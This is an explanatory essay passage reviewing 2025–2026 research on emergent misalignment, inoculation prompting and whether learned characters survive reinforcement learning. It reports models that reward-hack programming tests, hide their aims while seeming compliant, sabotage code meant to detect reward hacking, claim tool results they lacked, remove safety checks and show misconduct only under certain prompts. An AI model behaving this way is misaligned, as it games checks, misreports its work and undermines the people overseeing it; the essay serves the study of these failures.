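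So even harmless errors can have the effect. The researchers think it depends on whether the model "believes" the answer, by which they mean how much probability it gives that answer compared with the correct one. After training, the models wrote wrong answers but still gave the correct ones more probability on multiple-choice questions, which would be lying if a person did it.

This alone doesn't rule out that the nonsense itself caused the misalignment, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran a second experiment that kept the false claim the same. They wrote two sets of examples about each of 12 recent events. In the first set, the answers asserted a false outcome because they were written under instructions to do so. In the second, the answers came from a detailed imaginary world in which that outcome had really happened. Training on the second set generally left the model with less belief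 in the truth, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among models trained on the first set, misalignment was strongly correlated with how much belief in the truth remained (r = 0.96).

The two versions also differed in wording, and the imaginary world caused less misalignment even at the same level of remaining belief, so belief can't be the whole explanation. Still, the results fit the idea that a sincere mistake affects a model's conduct less than a lie does. That would also explain why natural human errors had so little effect.

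*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) separates competence from benevolence even more sharply. Models trained on incorrect advice became less able but almost never misaligned, like the devoted friend who knows nothing about medicine. This finding conflicts with OpenAI's results on bad advice. Models trained on the answers of an "evil" character became strongly misaligned but kept their abilities, like the swindler. In *Knowingly Wrong*, too, the misaligned models did nearly as well as before on a test of general knowledge.

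Models mostly seem to learn from text that different kinds of bad conduct go together, and they may learn this too broadly. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated themselves on six scales, including good or evil, honest or dishonest, and helpful or unhelpful. After bad training, their ratings got worse on all six, and a model trained on trivia rated itself worse than one trained on code. A human judge whose ratings all moved together like this would be showing a halo effect.

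Training a model on good work might likewise improve its conduct. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. But these examples were honest as well as competent, and the model had behaved well before the bad training, so it may only have returned to its earlier behaviour. Neither result shows that more skill would make a model kinder than it was originally.

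### Learning to cheat

Reinforcement learning can teach a commercial model bad conduct by accident, even though nobody sets out to train it on wrong answers. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn a high score without doing the task, as the boat in the racing game did.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether learning to cheat leads a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to do things it had not been trained to do. It cooperated with malicious users and hid its aims while appearing to go along with its developers. When asked to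 help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the training with one change, an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated in over 99 per cent of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This technique is now called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully, as praise for real bullying would.

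The model learned the same tricks in both versions, so skill can't explain the difference in conduct. That difference seems to come from what the cheating implied about the character doing it. The experiment is also more realistic than the ones with insecure code because the tasks came from Anthropic's own training, though the researchers supplied the tricks.

OpenAI saw a narrower effect. A model in its o3-mini family learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks but gave no misaligned answers on the main test. However, it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Wang and colleagues found much the same in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of cheating. The two companies used different models and tests, so it's hard to say why learning to cheat led to a wider range of bad behaviour in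 one case than in the other.

Inoculation may also hide some of the misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made the falsehoods acceptable. When they later gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had been trained on another model's. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own answers, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to Anthropic's method.

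Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide misconduct in a similar way. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90 per cent insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When it was instructed to answer in the form of code, 25 per cent of its answers were misaligned. On the character account, such a model has learned to play two different assistant characters and when to play each one.

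### How far the effect can be repeated

Other attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models, both among the three largest, became consistently more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Stopping the training earlier mostly avoided the effect. If the effect comes from text, larger models should show it more, because they generally learn more of the patterns in text, but two models are very little evidence for a trend.

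Size is not the only influence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that they differed greatly in how easily bad training misaligned them. The two newest were the most resistant, but newer models were not more resistant across the group as a whole.

Some of the effect may come from irrelevant details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's very fast recoveries too.

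The effect doesn't spread evenly across tasks, either. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that when asked to tutor, whatever the subject, models trained to be bad tutors misbehaved more than models trained to give bad critiques. Similarly, someone who cheats on his taxes may be honest with his friends.

The effect has appeared in models from several developers and after several kinds of training, so it is probably real. But a developer can't assume that a particular model will show it, or that a model that passes the standard questions is free of it.

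### If more ability comes from reinforcement learning

What models learn from human text matters only while it still influences what they do. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, and Byrnes expects this kind of goal-seeking to replace imitation. It is unclear whether the characters that models learn from text would survive this change.

Reinforcement learning can work without any human text, which is one reason to think models might not learn the human link. Programs that started from random numbers have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, so a capable agent doesn't need a human character. Marks and colleagues also mention small language models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. If future systems learn to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings, their training may have little to build on, because no character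 in human writing will have done anything similar. Anthropic raises the same worry about models with longer and more intensive training.

Later training can also change more than the assistant's own answers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a maths problem about dice and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude, which tends to prefer the dice problem, completed the user's sentence with the coin result that selected it 88 per cent of the time and with the result that selected the poisoning plan 1 per cent of the time. In a series of such tests, the version with no later training usually treated the two results as about equally likely. This might mean that the model has acquired preferences of its own, separate from any character, or only that the assistant's preferences affect everything it writes.

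However, it is usually easier for training to adapt something a model already has than to build a replacement, just as evolution adapted the same bones into wings, flippers and hands. A person could also do most of what developers train assistants to do, such as answering questions and writing programs, so a human-like character suits that work well. Developers used considerably more reinforcement learning during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that thinking about characters became less useful for predicting what models do. They based this on their impressions from working with the models every day and did not measure it.

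The best evidence on this side comes from experiments in which reinforcement learning itself brought out a character. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for giving wrong answers, without showing it any examples to copy. A score contains very little information about what sort of assistant to be, yet the model became misaligned in several fields and sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. MacDiarmid's model also went from cheating to much broader misconduct under reinforcement learning. These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning simply bypasses what a model has learned from text. They can't show what would happen after far more reinforcement learning, or on tasks that no human has done.

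For now, the case that the characters survive seems slightly stronger, but their survival would be good only if the training rewards honest work. If a model links different kinds of bad conduct, earning high scores by cheating will make it behave worse in general, whereas without that link it might only cheat. As tasks become harder to check, developers will probably reward more cheating without noticing it.
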